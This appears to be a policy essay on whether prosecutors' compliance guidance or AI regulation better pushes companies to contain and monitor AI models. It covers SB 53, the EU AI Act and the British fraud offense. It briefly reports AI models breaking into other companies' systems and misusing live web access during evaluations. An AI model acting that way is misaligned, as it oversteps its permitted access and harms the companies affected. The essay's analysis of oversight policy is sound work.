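Guidance is usually faster than legislation, though SB 53 shows that legislation needn't be slow. The more important difference is that guidance matters only when prosecutors can prove a crime, while regulation can penalize weak controls before anything goes wrong. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $5 million a year. Without it, there is a 30% chance each year that a model breaks into another company's systems, and a 2% chance that prosecutors could prove a crime if it did. If a good compliance program would then save the developer $500 million, the guidance makes containment worth only $3 million a year. Now suppose a regulator has a 20% chance each year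 of finding the weak containment and fining the developer $50 million. Avoiding that fine is worth $10 million a year, so the developer would pay for containment.

These figures are invented, and regulation has the larger effect only because the fine is large. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the same chance of discovery makes containment worth $200,000. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, so state penalties alone are unlikely to change its budget. The largest European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

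For the pharmacy chain, however, the prosecutors' questions matter more than these model laws. None of the laws covers the chain, so they give it no additional reason to monitor its billing agent. But false claims to a government health program can be a crime, so the prosecutors' questions are directly relevant.

### The British offense

Britain has a form of law between guidance and regulation. Since 1 September 2025, a large organization has been guilty of an offense if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organization had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that senior managers knew. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million.

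In the United States, a good compliance program mostly helps a company persuade prosecutors to be lenient. A British company can use its program as a complete defense at trial if it proves to the jury that its procedures were reasonable. The government's guidance on those procedures covers familiar topics such as risk assessment, training and monitoring. It isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks losing the defense, so the guidance has a clearer legal role than the ECCP.

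The defense doesn't make the standard precise. A similar defense has existed for bribery since 2011, and in 2018 a jury rejected it for Skansen Interiors, a firm of about 30 people that had itself reported the bribery. Small firms could learn from the verdict that a few general policies were not enough, but not what would have been enough.

The fraud offense also has the same gap for AI as American law, because a person must first commit fraud and an AI agent isn't a person. Parliament could close the gap by making it an offense to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system, with reasonable testing and containment as the defense. This offense would apply even if no one had intended the harm, which is the kind of case American prosecutors have the most trouble with. It would still apply only after serious harm had occurred, so it wouldn't reach a careless developer whose system hadn't caused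 any.

### What developers say about their own controls

Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous model capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three policies came before the ECCP mentioned AI and before any binding law on such models took effect. The companies explained the policies mainly as a response to the dangers of more capable models. They also had commercial and political reasons to look responsible, and governments had already begun asking for voluntary commitments.

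Voluntary policies are easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety disclosures and that a legal requirement would stop them. Anthropic may benefit from a law that imposes the same costs on its rivals, but that would not make its argument wrong. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as Soares reported.

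The clearest recent changes in containment followed the incidents. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its models had misused it. No frontier developer appears to have publicly cited the Justice Department's guidance as the reason for a control. The December memo is only days old, but the ECCP's AI questions have been public for more than two years. Companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so the guidance could have had some influence that outsiders can't see.

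Voluntary programs also need a clear reward. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether President Trump's June 2026 order on early government access to models will work, because companies can't tell what they would get in return. Companies considering an expensive control to satisfy prosecutors face similar uncertainty, though they at least know that a decision not to prosecute is worth a great deal.

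### Ordinary deployers

For most American companies that use AI, the case for guidance is strong partly because little regulation competes with it. A manufacturer, a hotel group and a pharmacy chain could all use the same questions to decide what their AI agents may do and what records to keep. A statute covering all three would probably be either very general or full of exceptions. These companies also have lawyers and compliance officers who already follow the Justice Department's publications.

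The case for regulation is that companies respond faster when they can be punished for lacking the control itself. Brokers started saving employees' text messages after the SEC fined their competitors, and listed companies wrote clawback policies because they were required to. A legislature could get most hospitals to keep their billing agent's logs for two years by requiring it, but it would have much more trouble writing a rule for how closely a pharmacist should read the agent's claims.

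Guidance therefore probably has more influence than AI-specific regulation on American deployers today, at least where their AI could plausibly be involved in a crime. In banking, securities and other fields with existing duties to keep records or monitor transactions, regulators probably matter more. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of deployers why they adopted their AI controls, so both judgments rest on incentives and on experience in other fields.

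### Frontier developers

The case for guidance is weaker for companies that train the most advanced models, because much of the danger they create breaks no law. Guidance still gives them some reason to be careful. A developer convicted of a crime could lose its government contracts, which would hurt far more than a $1 million state fine. Prosecutors can also look at any part of the business, including parts that no AI law covers, and compare a signatory's conduct with its promises in the Accord.

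Regulation can reach a developer before anyone commits a crime, and regulators can employ people who understand how models escape. But the laws in force leave developers to write many of their own standards. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

On balance, European regulation has the better chance of changing how developers test and contain models, because European officials can ask about containment directly and impose fines large enough to matter. That depends on the Commission's reading of the research exemption. If a court rejected that reading and decided that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, developers would have much less to fear from European regulators during testing, when the known break-ins happened.

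### Why each may need the other

Regulation can give prosecutors evidence. A developer that must publish a safety framework and report incidents creates a record of what it promised and knew. If its executives then lie to federal investigators about an incident, prosecutors can charge the lie as a crime and ask whether the framework described real controls or a paper program.

Guidance can help regulators in turn. A law can require a developer to isolate its models, but engineers' understanding of good isolation may change every few months, and officials can revise guidance at that pace. They can also ask whether a control works, which a company may never have checked if it only files the required documents. The EU relies on this idea in combining a binding act with a voluntary code, as Germany did in combining a compulsory privacy officer with advisory regulators.

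American factories that promised to police themselves followed through more often when regulators inspected them heavily, which suggests that self-policing and regulation work better together. However, factory inspectors knew what pollution to look for and had instruments to measure it. AI regulators know less about what to look for and have fewer ways to measure it, so a developer that must satisfy both regulators and prosecutors could write two sets of documents without improving its containment.

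Enforcement guidance and regulation can also conflict. Because a report to a state generally doesn't count as voluntary disclosure to the Justice Department, a developer's lawyers may want to delay telling California about a break-in until they know whether anyone committed a crime. The state wants the report early so that others can protect themselves. The Justice Department could remove much of this conflict by giving full credit to a company that reports to a state AI regulator first and to prosecutors soon afterward.
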